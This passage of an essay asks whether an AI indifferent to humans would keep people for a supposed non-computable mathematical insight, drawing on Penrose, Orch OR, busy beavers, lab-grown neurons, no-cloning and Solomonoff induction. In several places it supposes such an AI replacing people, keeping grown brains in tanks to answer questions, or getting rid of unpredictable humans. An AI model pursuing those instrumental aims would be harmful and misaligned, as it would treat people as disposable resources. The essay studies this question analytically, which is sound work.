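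Deciding whether F deserves trust is the step that needs judgement, and it does come up in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that Lean was found in 2026 to have a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions.

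An infallible judge of consistency would be useful here, and would also be a halting oracle, for the reason given with Krajewski's theorem. People instead have about a century of experience with the axioms of set theory and an argument that those axioms make sense, and an AI can read about both.

### Problems that are merely too long

Most practical problems are finite, and every finite problem is computable. A van driver with 30 deliveries can make them in about 2.65 × 10^32 different orders. A program could try them all and pick the shortest, although at a billion orders a second it would need more than 8 million billion years. In practice, programs use faster methods instead, and have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points.

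Even the halting problem becomes computable once memory is limited. A computer that stores everything, including its place in the program, in one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it can be in at most 2^8,192 different states. If it runs without new input for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will keep repeating the same steps and never halt. In principle, watching it for long enough would therefore show whether it halts. But 2^8,192 is a number with 2,467 digits, and watching that many steps would take longer than the universe will last.

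An AI that designs chips, plans factories or tests software runs short of time and memory, so it would value anything that saved them. A person could help by working quickly, but doing a finite task quickly does not require any non-computable ability. The AI could get that speed from better algorithms or more hardware instead of from a person.

A defender of the hope could answer that a non-computable ability might first appear in finite tasks. Any AI has a program of a certain size, and it will eventually meet halting questions that it cannot answer in a reasonable time. Someone who saw the answers directly would outperform it long before questions of infinite scope arose. This is a fair reply, but the ability should then be visible when people work on small halting questions.

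### How people do on small halting questions

People have worked on such questions since 1962, when the mathematician Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver game. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps, and if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop. Goldbach's conjecture has been encoded as a 27-state machine, so knowing BB(27) would be enough to settle it, given time to run the machine.

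To establish BB(n), somebody has to find the record-holding machine and prove that every machine that runs longer never halts. Each claim that a machine never halts is a Π1 statement, which an oracle could decide without a proof.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine runs longer before halting. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but removing duplicates and irrelevant variations leaves about 181 million to check. Tristan Stérin started the Challenge, an online collaboration, in 2022, and it attracted many amateurs.

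Its members wrote programs called deciders, each of which proves that machines with a certain pattern of behaviour never halt. For example, one decider looks for machines that repeat the same moves forever while drifting along the tape. The deciders dealt with all but about a dozen machines, and people worked out individual proofs for the rest. A contributor known only as mxdys then put the whole argument into the proof checker Coq.

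People supplied the ideas and programs did most of the work. The human part was impressive, but all of it ended up as proofs that a program could check. Even for machines whose complete instructions fit in a table with ten entries, nobody relied on simply seeing that one would run for ever.

The sixth value was still unknown at the end of 2025. In June of that year, mxdys showed that it is larger than a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) containing N twos, where N is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. More than a thousand six-state machines remained undecided that year, and one of them, called Antihydra, shows how hard they can be to decide.

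Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, it will almost certainly never halt. The people who study the machine are confident that it runs for ever, but by the end of 2025 they had no proof. Their confidence rests on an estimate of probabilities, which a program can make just as well.

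The busy beaver results do not refute Lucas or Penrose, because real people with limited time tell us little about what human understanding can achieve in principle. But an AI would be keeping real people, and on the smallest halting questions they get stuck in the same places as programs.

### A chess position that fooled computers

Penrose has offered examples in which people do better than computers. In 2017, the Penrose Institute published a chess position with White to move. White has a king and four pawns, and Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Chess programs of the time evaluated it as an easy win for Black, but a decent human player soon sees that White can draw.

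Black's queen, rooks and king are trapped behind pawns that cannot move, and all three bishops are on dark squares, where they must stay. White's pawns are all on light squares, so if White leaves them there and moves the king only between light squares, Black can neither give check nor capture anything. White's only serious temptation is to take a rook with a pawn, which would free Black's pieces. Penrose had used a similar position in *Shadows of the Mind*, in which the chess computer Deep Thought took the rook and lost.

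The programs went wrong because they looked ahead a limited number of moves and then mostly counted pieces. The human player reasons about what can never happen, which resembles seeing that a program runs for ever but is easy to mechanise in this case. As long as White follows the plan, only the white king and the three bishops can move. There are 32 light squares for the king, 4,960 ways to place three identical bishops on 32 dark squares, and either player may be next to move. That makes fewer than 320,000 positions, and a short program could check them all and confirm that Black never makes progress.

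The puzzle showed a weakness in the chess programs of 2017. Their programmers had little reason to fix it, because such positions are rare. An AI with the same weakness might gain something from a human adviser until it wrote the short program.

### AI's mathematical record in 2026

By 2026 the comparison had also changed in mathematics, where Penrose thought human understanding had its clearest advantage. In September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes it as only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

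Also in September, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took people months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. But the mathematical ideas came from humans. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof follows three mathematicians' 1995 account of Wiles's argument.

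A formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, came in October. The human proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found many small slips in the published work and 34 more noteworthy problems.

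The biggest problem was in a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for the theorem, which they had to prove another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

This shows that expert mathematicians had accepted a faulty proof, which counts against treating their confidence as infallible. A follower of Penrose could reply that they were still right about the theorem, so their understanding went deeper than the written argument. It may have, since experts often have several reasons for believing a result, and an error in one need not matter. But that kind of understanding leads to beliefs that are usually true, and a program can have such beliefs too. In this case, the agents supplied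 the correct proof.

AI systems make mistakes too. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, three have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

These results do not refute the claim that human minds are non-computable. Every theorem on this list has a proof in a formal system, so even a 1950 program that printed all the theorems of that system would eventually have reached it. In 2026, programs began reaching such theorems fast enough to be useful. The disputed ability concerns a set of truths that no single program could generate in full, and no number of proved theorems can show that people lack it. The record does reduce what an AI would lose by ignoring the possibility, since nobody has yet produced an arithmetical truth that people know and programs could not also establish.

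### Whether an AI would need human understanding

Many mathematicians think that understanding matters more than lists of solved problems. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration on 11 September 2026 that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. They write that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject.

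Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this but not with the ranking. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and others solve problems mainly in order to understand, and he thinks it has been good to have both. His group at Cambridge had tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it, and he reports being disappointed that language models then succeeded without any such insights.

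Others question arguments that rely on understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since the natural world is full of things that people do not fully understand. He adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but doubts that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while remaining fundamentally limited in other ways.

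For an AI with no concern for people, understanding would be useful to the extent that it led to further results. Someone who knows why a theorem holds can often adapt the proof to a new problem, shorten it, or guess what else is true. An AI would want these benefits too, so it has an instrumental reason to understand its own proofs. It has much less reason to want humans to understand them. A good textbook breaks an argument into pieces that suit human memory and lifespan, but a system that can work with 17 million lines of Lean may need different pieces.

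Human concepts might still suggest ideas that an AI would otherwise miss. Torres reports a number theorist's opinion that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People created nearly all of that work. If mathematicians kept inventing fruitful concepts that AI systems failed to find, an AI would have some reason to let them continue. But the medallists do not claim that this talent is non-computable, and their case does not depend on it. They value human understanding for what it does for people and for mathematics, and their declaration would give an AI a reason to keep humans only if the AI shared some of that concern.

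## Whether an AI would need living people to get it

An AI that wanted answers no program could give would need whatever in people produced those answers, but it might be able to get that elsewhere. It might then stop needing people, as patients with diabetes stopped needing pigs and cattle for insulin. Until the 1980s, the insulin they injected came from the animals' pancreases. Then genetically engineered bacteria began to produce human insulin.

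Whether an AI could get the claimed non-computable insight without living people depends on where the insight comes from. Penrose, who has given the most detailed account, attributes it to a physical process in the brain.

### Why a quantum brain would not be enough

Penrose (1990), in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, assumes that minds depend on the same physical laws as everything else. If a mind does something non-computable, some physical law must therefore be non-computable too. He finds no such law among the known ones. Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, and Einstein's relativity all seem to be computable, meaning that a program given the starting conditions could work out what happens next as accurately as anyone liked.

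Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly, but a program can still follow their laws. However, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that the wave equation can turn computable starting conditions into a non-computable result, though only when those conditions are not smooth. Penrose doubts that this matters in nature.

Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in one place and being in another. To describe 300 particles with two possible states each, a program may need 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it can store these numbers and update them step by step. A quantum computer could therefore be much faster than an ordinary one, but it could not do anything non-computable,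 as Penrose accepts.

That leaves measurement. When someone measures a particle in a superposition, one of the possible results appears, and quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this the collapse of the wave function. The introduction to a debate by Penrose, Severino and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence*, describes collapse as the only part of modern physics that no algorithm can reproduce.

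If collapse is merely random, this is true but gives the brain no useful ability. No program can predict a series of fair coin tosses, but the tosses don't reveal which programs halt. Suppose a machine that tosses coins as it works answers each question of some kind correctly more than half the time. An ordinary program could find the right answers without tossing any coins. For each question, it could try every possible sequence of one toss, then two, then three, until more than half the sequences of some length led to the same answer, which would be the right one.

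Penrose therefore needs collapse to follow a law that is neither random nor computable, and no such law is known. In his 2016 reply, *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson admires Penrose for accepting this, and writes that he is almost the only AI sceptic who has tried to name a physical property that would set brains apart from all existing computers. But Aaronson sees no compelling reason to believe that any physical process can solve uncomputable problems.

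### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Penrose developed his proposal with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona. They call it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, and they review it at length in Hameroff and Penrose (2014), *Consciousness in the universe*. "Reduction" means collapse, and it is "objective" because it happens by itself, without needing a measurement.

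The idea starts from gravity. According to general relativity, mass bends space and time. An object in a superposition of two places should therefore put space-time into a superposition of two shapes, and Penrose thinks that such a state is unstable. On average it lasts for about

τ ≈ ħ / E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. E_G is an energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. For an object in two places, it is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their gravitational attraction. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already proposed a similar formula.

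Heavier objects collapse sooner. A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, in a superposition of two places that do not overlap, would collapse in about a tenth of a second. A droplet a tenth as wide would take a few hours, and one ten times as wide about a millionth of a second. This would explain why nobody sees a chair in two places, even though electrons can stay in superposition for a very long time.

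Hameroff and Penrose propose that quantum superpositions form in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre across that help give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving material around. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulin molecules. According to the theory, huge numbers of these molecules across many neurons enter a shared superposition, which collapses when it reaches the limit set by Penrose's formula. In their view, the collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and its result influences which neurons fire. The theory is called "orchestrated" because the structure of the cell is supposed to organise the process.

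Hameroff and Penrose suggest, as an example, that there might be 40 such moments a second. Each superposition would then have to last 25 milliseconds, and the formula gives an E_G of about 4 × 10^-33 joules. This is about a hundred-trillionth of the energy of one photon of visible light.

Nothing described so far is non-computable. In his 1996 reply to critics, Penrose explains that the important question is which of the possible states results, rather than when. The outcome could change the strength of connections among thousands of neurons at once. In Diósi's model and others like it, the outcome is random. Penrose expects a complete theory to replace chance with a non-computable rule, but he calls his reasons for this "far from conclusive".

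He also thinks the rule would have to be more powerful than a halting oracle. Gödel's method works against a machine with a halting oracle too, so he believes such a machine could not match human understanding either. If he is right, an AI would gain even more from the ability than from the oracle in the last section. But he has not stated the rule, and the formula for the time of collapse does not specify it.

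### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition is easily disturbed. When a passing molecule reacts differently to the two states, it carries away a record of the difference, and the superposition no longer has any effect that the brain could use. Physicists call this decoherence. In 1990, before he knew about microtubules, Penrose thought the brain too "hot" to preserve quantum effects for long.

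The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10^-13 seconds. This is 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds, and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes that such a short duration would seem to make quantum effects irrelevant.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed the two states were 24 millionths of a millimetre apart, whereas Orch OR requires a separation no larger than an atomic nucleus. After this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short. They suggested that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might protect it for 10 to 100 milliseconds. That would be long enough, but the estimate was theoretical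 and relied on favourable conditions inside the cell.

Nick Mavromatos, Andreas Mershin and Dimitri Nanopoulos published another estimate in 2025. They treat the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves, and they calculate that superpositions could last about a millionth of a second. Even if their model is correct, that time is 25,000 times shorter than Hameroff and Penrose's example requires.

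### Experiments on collapse and on microtubules

Physicists have tested the part of the theory that concerns gravity. In Diósi's version, collapse gives particles small random kicks, which make charged particles give off radiation. Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu, Diósi and others looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. They monitored a germanium crystal for about two months and counted 576 photons in the relevant energy range, compared with the roughly 506 they expected from known sources.

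The excess was far too small for the simplest version of the model. The model predicts more radiation when each particle's mass is spread less widely. The simplest version takes the spread from the crystal itself, about 0.05 × 10^-10 metres. The results, published in 2020, require a spread at least ten times as wide. In 2022 several of the same physicists concluded that the simplest versions of Orch OR based on this kind of collapse were highly implausible.

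Penrose said in 2020 that he had never been comfortable with the random kicks and that his latest model produced no radiation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against Diósi's simplest model but does not refute Penrose's.

Other experiments test whether microtubules are involved in consciousness. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules. The rats then breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane at 4%, and the researchers measured how long they took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on their backs. With the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect compared with the variation between animals.

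This is some evidence that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, as Hameroff has long argued. But microtubules also carry materials around the neuron and support its structure, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness without any quantum effect. Losing a reflex is also only an indirect sign of losing consciousness.

An older objection to the idea that consciousness depends on microtubules is that colchicine, a gout drug, breaks them down, yet patients who take it remain conscious. Penrose answers that little of the drug reaches the brain, and that most microtubules there are unusually stable anyway. He adds that animals given colchicine directly in the brain develop a kind of dementia.

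In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs of a quantum effect called superradiance in networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules. In superradiance, many molecules give off light together faster than they would separately. In 1996 Penrose discussed a different proposal for superradiance in microtubules and warned that it might not be the kind of quantum activity his theory needs.

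None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is non-computable. Even if researchers found a superposition that lasted 25 milliseconds in a neuron, its collapse might still be random. Detecting collapse at exactly the rate Penrose predicts would also not show what, if anything, determines the outcome.

Penrose does not expect a direct experiment to settle this. He compares it with determinism, which physicists attributed to the world because Newton's theory was deterministic and had passed other tests. He hopes for a new theory whose equations are provably non-computable and whose other predictions turn out to be right. He had no such theory in 1996. He still defends the general idea. In FQxI's video *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, released in November 2026, he explains at a 2024 event why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

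### Building a device that uses the same physics

If Penrose is right, an AI running on ordinary chips would lack an ability that people have, because its hardware would not use the right physics. It could then try to get better hardware. Aaronson describes Penrose's theory as giving the brain "what amounts to a big hardware upgrade". He means this as a criticism, since he does not see how an upgrade would make consciousness less mysterious, but the description also suggests that things other than brains could have the same upgrade.

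Penrose agrees that this is possible in principle. In 1990 he wrote that a properly intelligent device would have to harness non-computable physics, although nobody then understood enough to design one. He told Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, that such knowledge could let people build a "non-human (maybe not even a biological) device that is genuinely intelligent". At the 2018 debate in Milan that Penrose and colleagues record, he again raised the possibility of a conscious device. It would have to bring together the elementary events from which he thinks consciousness arises, in surroundings that allowed an orchestrated collapse.

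He therefore objects to computers rather than to artificial minds. Campero and colleagues similarly point out that the view that consciousness requires analogue processing could rule out consciousness in digital computers but not in neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware designed to work like nerve tissue. Even Lucas allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon that had a mind of its own. Turchin, who hopes that an AI would keep humans for such an ability, concedes that a mature AI could exploit its mechanism without them.

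Penrose could answer that a computer would never manage this, because physics requires understanding and computers have none. That answer would be hard to reconcile with what AI systems did in mathematics in 2026. The AI might also be able to use physics that people had already worked out. If it were too limited to do research, it would have an extra reason to keep scientists, but only until they had built the device.

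### Growing the tissue instead

The AI might not need to understand the physics. Parents produce working brains without knowing how neurons work, and researchers can grow neurons in a laboratory without knowing whether the cells' microtubules do anything unusual.

Companies already sell computers that contain living human neurons. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. The neurons were connected to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical signals encoded the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play.

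In March 2025 the company launched the CL1, a machine priced at about $35,000. It keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months and lets users send them signals and record their responses. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out online access to small clusters of human neurons.

None of these machines does anything non-computable, and an ordinary program plays Pong far better. But they show that human neurons can take in information and affect a computer's output without being part of a person. The neurons come from stem cells, which scientists can make from an adult's blood or skin and multiply in the laboratory. The donor does not have to stay alive. Cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient, have been multiplying in laboratories since 1951, the year she died.

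A dish of neurons may be too small to produce non-computable insight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times as many as DishBrain, and a person needs years of education to become a mathematician. The ability might appear only in a complete brain that had grown up among other people. The AI would then have a reason to keep some people, at least until it could grow and teach such brains itself.

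But a brain grown to have the abilities of an educated adult would presumably be a person. The AI would then literally depend on living people, but it could still decide how many to make and how they lived. It could keep brains in tanks and have them do nothing but answer questions about programs. The AI would have a reason to preserve the ability, but the outcome might be terrible for the people who had it.

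The AI might not even need human cells. Penrose and colleagues report that he thinks animals such as dogs and mice are probably conscious too, because they also have microtubules. If the unusual physics occurs in all these brains, humans may be better at mathematics because of how their neurons are connected, and an AI could study and copy those connections.

### A mind outside physics

Someone could avoid the substitution argument by denying that the ability is physical. Gödel told Hao Wang that he thought the mind was separate from matter and expected science to show this, perhaps by finding that the brain had too few nerve cells to do what the mind does. If an immaterial mind produced the answers, an AI could copy every atom of a brain and still not get those answers.

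Hameroff and Penrose reject this approach, which they describe as the view that consciousness can influence matter but is distinct from physical actions and not controlled by physical laws. They place it outside science, though a defender could reply that something can exist even if science cannot study it. But the view offers no mechanism to examine, so an AI would have little reason to think it is true of people and false of computers.

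The view also protects people only if immaterial minds are hard to obtain. Most people who believe in such minds think that every new baby has one, so one may come with any working human brain. If so, an AI could get a mind by growing a brain, without understanding how the two are connected. To rule this out, a defender of the view would have to add that minds come only with brains that develop in the ordinary way, or only with beings that God chooses. An AI could not exclude these possibilities, but nothing in Lucas's or Penrose's arguments supports them.

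### People who cannot be copied

In the 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson offers a different idea about what might make people special, one that requires no new physics. He starts from the fact that anyone can copy a program, rerun it from the same starting point or restore it from a backup. Nobody knows how to do this with a brain, and the laws of physics may forbid it.

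The relevant law is the no-cloning theorem, which states that no device can copy every unknown quantum state. The main step of the proof is short. Call two different states A and B, and suppose that a copier turns A into AA and B into BB. Quantum mechanics requires that a device given a superposition produces the matching superposition of its results, so the copier turns A + B into AA + BB. But two copies of A + B would be

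(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB,

which is a different state. So the copier fails on A + B. Measuring the state first and then building a copy doesn't work either, because a measurement generally reveals only part of the state and destroys the rest.

Whether this matters for people depends on how much detail makes someone who they are. Aaronson considers two possibilities. Neurons and synapses may form a "clean digital abstraction layer", with only noise below it. A copy would then need only ordinary information, and the theorem would be irrelevant. Or a copy might have to be accurate down to the molecules. A machine could then still move someone's exact state to Mars by quantum teleportation, but only by destroying the original. Penrose made the same point about teleportation in 1990.

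If the second possibility is correct, nobody could reliably predict a person's choices far into the future without measurements that would fundamentally change that person. Aaronson imagines particles that have been in unknown quantum states since shortly after the Big Bang. Some enter people's heads and affect the channels that make neurons fire, and these effects grow until they change a decision. Because nobody knows the particles' initial states, nobody could calculate even the odds of that decision, whereas physicists can calculate exact probabilities for ordinary quantum randomness.

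This would make each person irreplaceable, but a thing that cannot be copied is valuable to an AI only if the AI has a use for that particular thing. The exact quantum state of a cup of tea is also impossible to copy, and nobody minds losing it. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from making more things of the same kind. Physicists cannot copy an unknown state of a particle, but they can prepare as many similar particles as they like. Likewise, an AI could not make an exact copy of Aaronson, but if it needed one of his abilities, it could build or train something else with that ability.

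Unpredictability is not obviously useful to an AI. An AI that needs random numbers can get them from a cheap quantum device. An AI that wants to predict what will happen might regard unpredictable people as a nuisance, and their unpredictability would then be a reason to get rid of them rather than keep them.

Aaronson says that human specialness in his sense is "no defense against an AI that decides that it doesn't care". He therefore proposes that developers make AIs care by training them in what he calls a new religion. Its first commandment would be to look for and value intelligent, creative beings that cannot be copied or backed up. AIs would not destroy or enslave such beings, or turn them into digital versions against their will. They would give them as much autonomy as possible and even defer to their wishes. Governments would require this training until someone found another way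 to make AI safe.

Aaronson's main reason is that beings who cannot be copied get only one chance, whereas a deleted program can be restored. He thinks this is less arbitrary than favouring creatures because they are biological. A reader of his blog objected that bacteria and quantum computers would qualify too. Aaronson replied that the intelligence must be inseparable from the hardware that makes it uncopyable. An ordinary AI that took some of its input from a quantum-scale lava lamp would not qualify, because it would show basically the same intelligent behaviour with the lamp disconnected.

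Aaronson says he is not sure the idea would help. It does not require people to have abilities an AI lacks, but developers would have to be able to give the AI a lasting final value. If they could do that, they could also train it to value people directly.

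## How an AI could test the claim

An AI that had read Lucas, Penrose and their critics might still be undecided about whether people can do what no program can. It could then test this by asking people questions and checking their answers. Glymour and Kelly (1990) apparently doubted that such a test could settle the matter, since they titled their commentary on Penrose's first book *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*.

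No record of correct answers could prove that a non-computable ability produced them. Suppose people judged whether each of a million programs halts, and were right every time. A program that stored those million answers and printed them in order would have the same record. Some program would also print everything that people will ever say, because that list is finite too. Martin Davis makes the general point in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006) that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from a non-computable one.

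The AI could rule out a stored list of answers by asking new questions, but it could not rule out better programs. Taranovsky, in *On Hypercomputation*, discusses a "weak hypercomputer", Harvey Friedman's term for a source that correctly answers whether each program up to a certain length halts. Some ordinary program gives all the same answers. Taranovsky (2004) explains in *Re: On Hypercomputation* that this program needs only one extra fact, which is which program within that length runs longest before halting. With that fact it can settle every other case, just as someone who knew a busy beaver number could. People can read only programs of limited length, so even perfect human judges might be no more than weak hypercomputers.

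This argument may prove too much. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, worries that it would also show that nobody can know that an ordinary computer multiplies, since we have checked only finitely many of its answers. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, point out that anyone can find out how a digital computer works and, at least in principle, verify its program for all inputs. The brain is different because nobody has a similar description of it. Still, Chow is right that we can't expect proof, and he suggests asking instead what could lead us to believe that a machine was a hypercomputer.

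A physical theory might let an AI test the claim. Taranovsky imagines one whose predictions depend essentially on infinite sets. In this scenario, experiments confirm the predictions, the theory and experiments together settle many open questions in mathematics, and people can also prove most of the results. Such a theory of the brain, like the one Penrose hopes for, would be better evidence than a list of answers. Without one, the AI would have only the answers as evidence.

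### Why "never halts" is harder to check

The AI could check only some of a person's answers, because running a program can confirm that it halts but never that it runs forever. If she wrongly says that a program halts, the AI would never discover the mistake by running it. If she says that a program never halts, running it could prove her wrong but not right.

The AI could also ask her for a proof. If the program halts, the number of steps it takes is proof enough. If it never halts, the formal system the AI trusts may contain no proof of that. Even if a proof exists, the AI may not know how long to search for it. Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement of an undecidable kind, a maximum length for its shortest proof. With such a rule, a program could decide these statements by trying every proof up to that length, which contradicts their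 undecidability.

An AI can sometimes use questions to confirm an answer that it cannot work out itself. Suppose someone claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, rather than the same network drawn in two ways. The AI secretly picks one at random, shuffles the labels on its dots, shows her the result, and asks which network it picked. She will always be right if the networks differ and she can tell them apart. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

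These methods work for every problem that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, but they can't work for the halting problem. A participant in the online discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* points out that someone with enough ordinary computing power could simulate every possible exchange and find the answers that would convince the questioner. If a fixed number of rounds could reliably show whether a program halts, the same simulation would solve the halting problem.

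### Solomonoff induction and the aliens' box

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method of learning from experience, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats all observations as one long string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit as follows.

1. Take every program that gives probabilities for the next digit.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra binary digit in the program's length, so that simpler hypotheses start with more weight.
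3. After each observation, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.
4. Predict the next digit by averaging the programs' probabilities in proportion to their weights.

After a hundred 1s in a row, the short program "always 1" still has its full weight, while "a fair coin" has 1/2^100 of its original weight. The halting problem prevents any computer from carrying out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without giving a prediction.

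Every hypothesis on the list is a program. No program gives all the answers of a halting oracle, so the hypothesis "this source is a halting oracle" is missing from the list. In effect it has probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

The computer engineer Wei Dai thought this was a serious flaw. His *is induction unformalizable?* (2005) tells a story in which aliens offer to sell Earth sealed black boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a version of Solomonoff's method, and it announces that halting oracles have zero probability, so the box must have been right by chance.

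Dai considers basing the method on machines that have a halting oracle. The method would then accept the aliens' box, but it would give zero probability to a more powerful box that solved the halting problem for those machines. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) argues that no precisely defined set of starting probabilities can avoid this kind of problem. "The first object given less than some absurdly small probability" is a short description, so the object it describes should have had a higher probability.

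Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, replied in the same exchange that Solomonoff's method does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to predict at least as well as any program could. If each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a 50% prediction loses one bit and a confident correct one loses almost nothing. If a rival program has a starting weight of 2^-100, the method gives the actual observations at least 2^-100 times the probability that the rival gave them. Its total score is therefore never more than 100 bits worse than the rival's, even after billions of observations and even if the world contains halting oracles. If human scientists are computable, their confidence in the box can give them at most a limited advantage.

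The AI in Dai's story would also be wrong to attribute the box's success to chance. One short hypothesis is that whenever somebody finds out whether a program halts, the result matches the box's answer. A program can use this rule because it reads the box's answers from earlier observations instead of computing them. Each confirmed answer doubles the rule's weight relative to guessing. After a few dozen more confirmations than are needed to offset the rule's length, Solomonoff's method would assign a high probability to the box passing the next check.

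The same reply works for a variant in the online discussion, in which the aliens sell a sheet with a thousand digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. No program can compute all of omega's digits. A participant argues that Solomonoff induction would always give the next digit on the sheet a 50% chance of being correct, no matter how many others had checked out. But the sheet is an observation, and "the true digits match the sheet" is a short rule, so Solomonoff induction could learn to trust the sheet as more digits checked out.

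Dai also objected that a being with a halting oracle and more could work out what Solomonoff's method was going to guess and always make the opposite happen. The simple program "always guess 0" would then make infinitely more correct guesses than Solomonoff's method. Yudkowsky answered that the method's probabilities would move towards 50%, so its total score would be worse by only a limited amount. Dai also pointed out that a person might build a hypercomputer, think with it, and possibly beat the method. An AI that consulted non-computable people would be in a similar position, so Yudkowsky's guarantee does not rule out that it would gain something from them.

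A real AI can reason about more than programs. It can give a credence to any statement it can express, including "people have a non-computable ability", much as the market described by Garrabrant and colleagues sets prices for statements that may never be settled. If that credence starts above zero, evidence can change it.

### Testing predictions that no program can make

Kelly and Schulte (1995) proved in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* that a program can refute with certainty some theories whose predictions no program can derive. By their definition, a method refutes a theory with certainty if, whatever the data, it eventually rejects the theory if it is false and never rejects it if it is true. Their result contradicts the natural assumption, which Taranovsky later made in *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, that we can compare a theory with data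 only if we can compute what the theory predicts.

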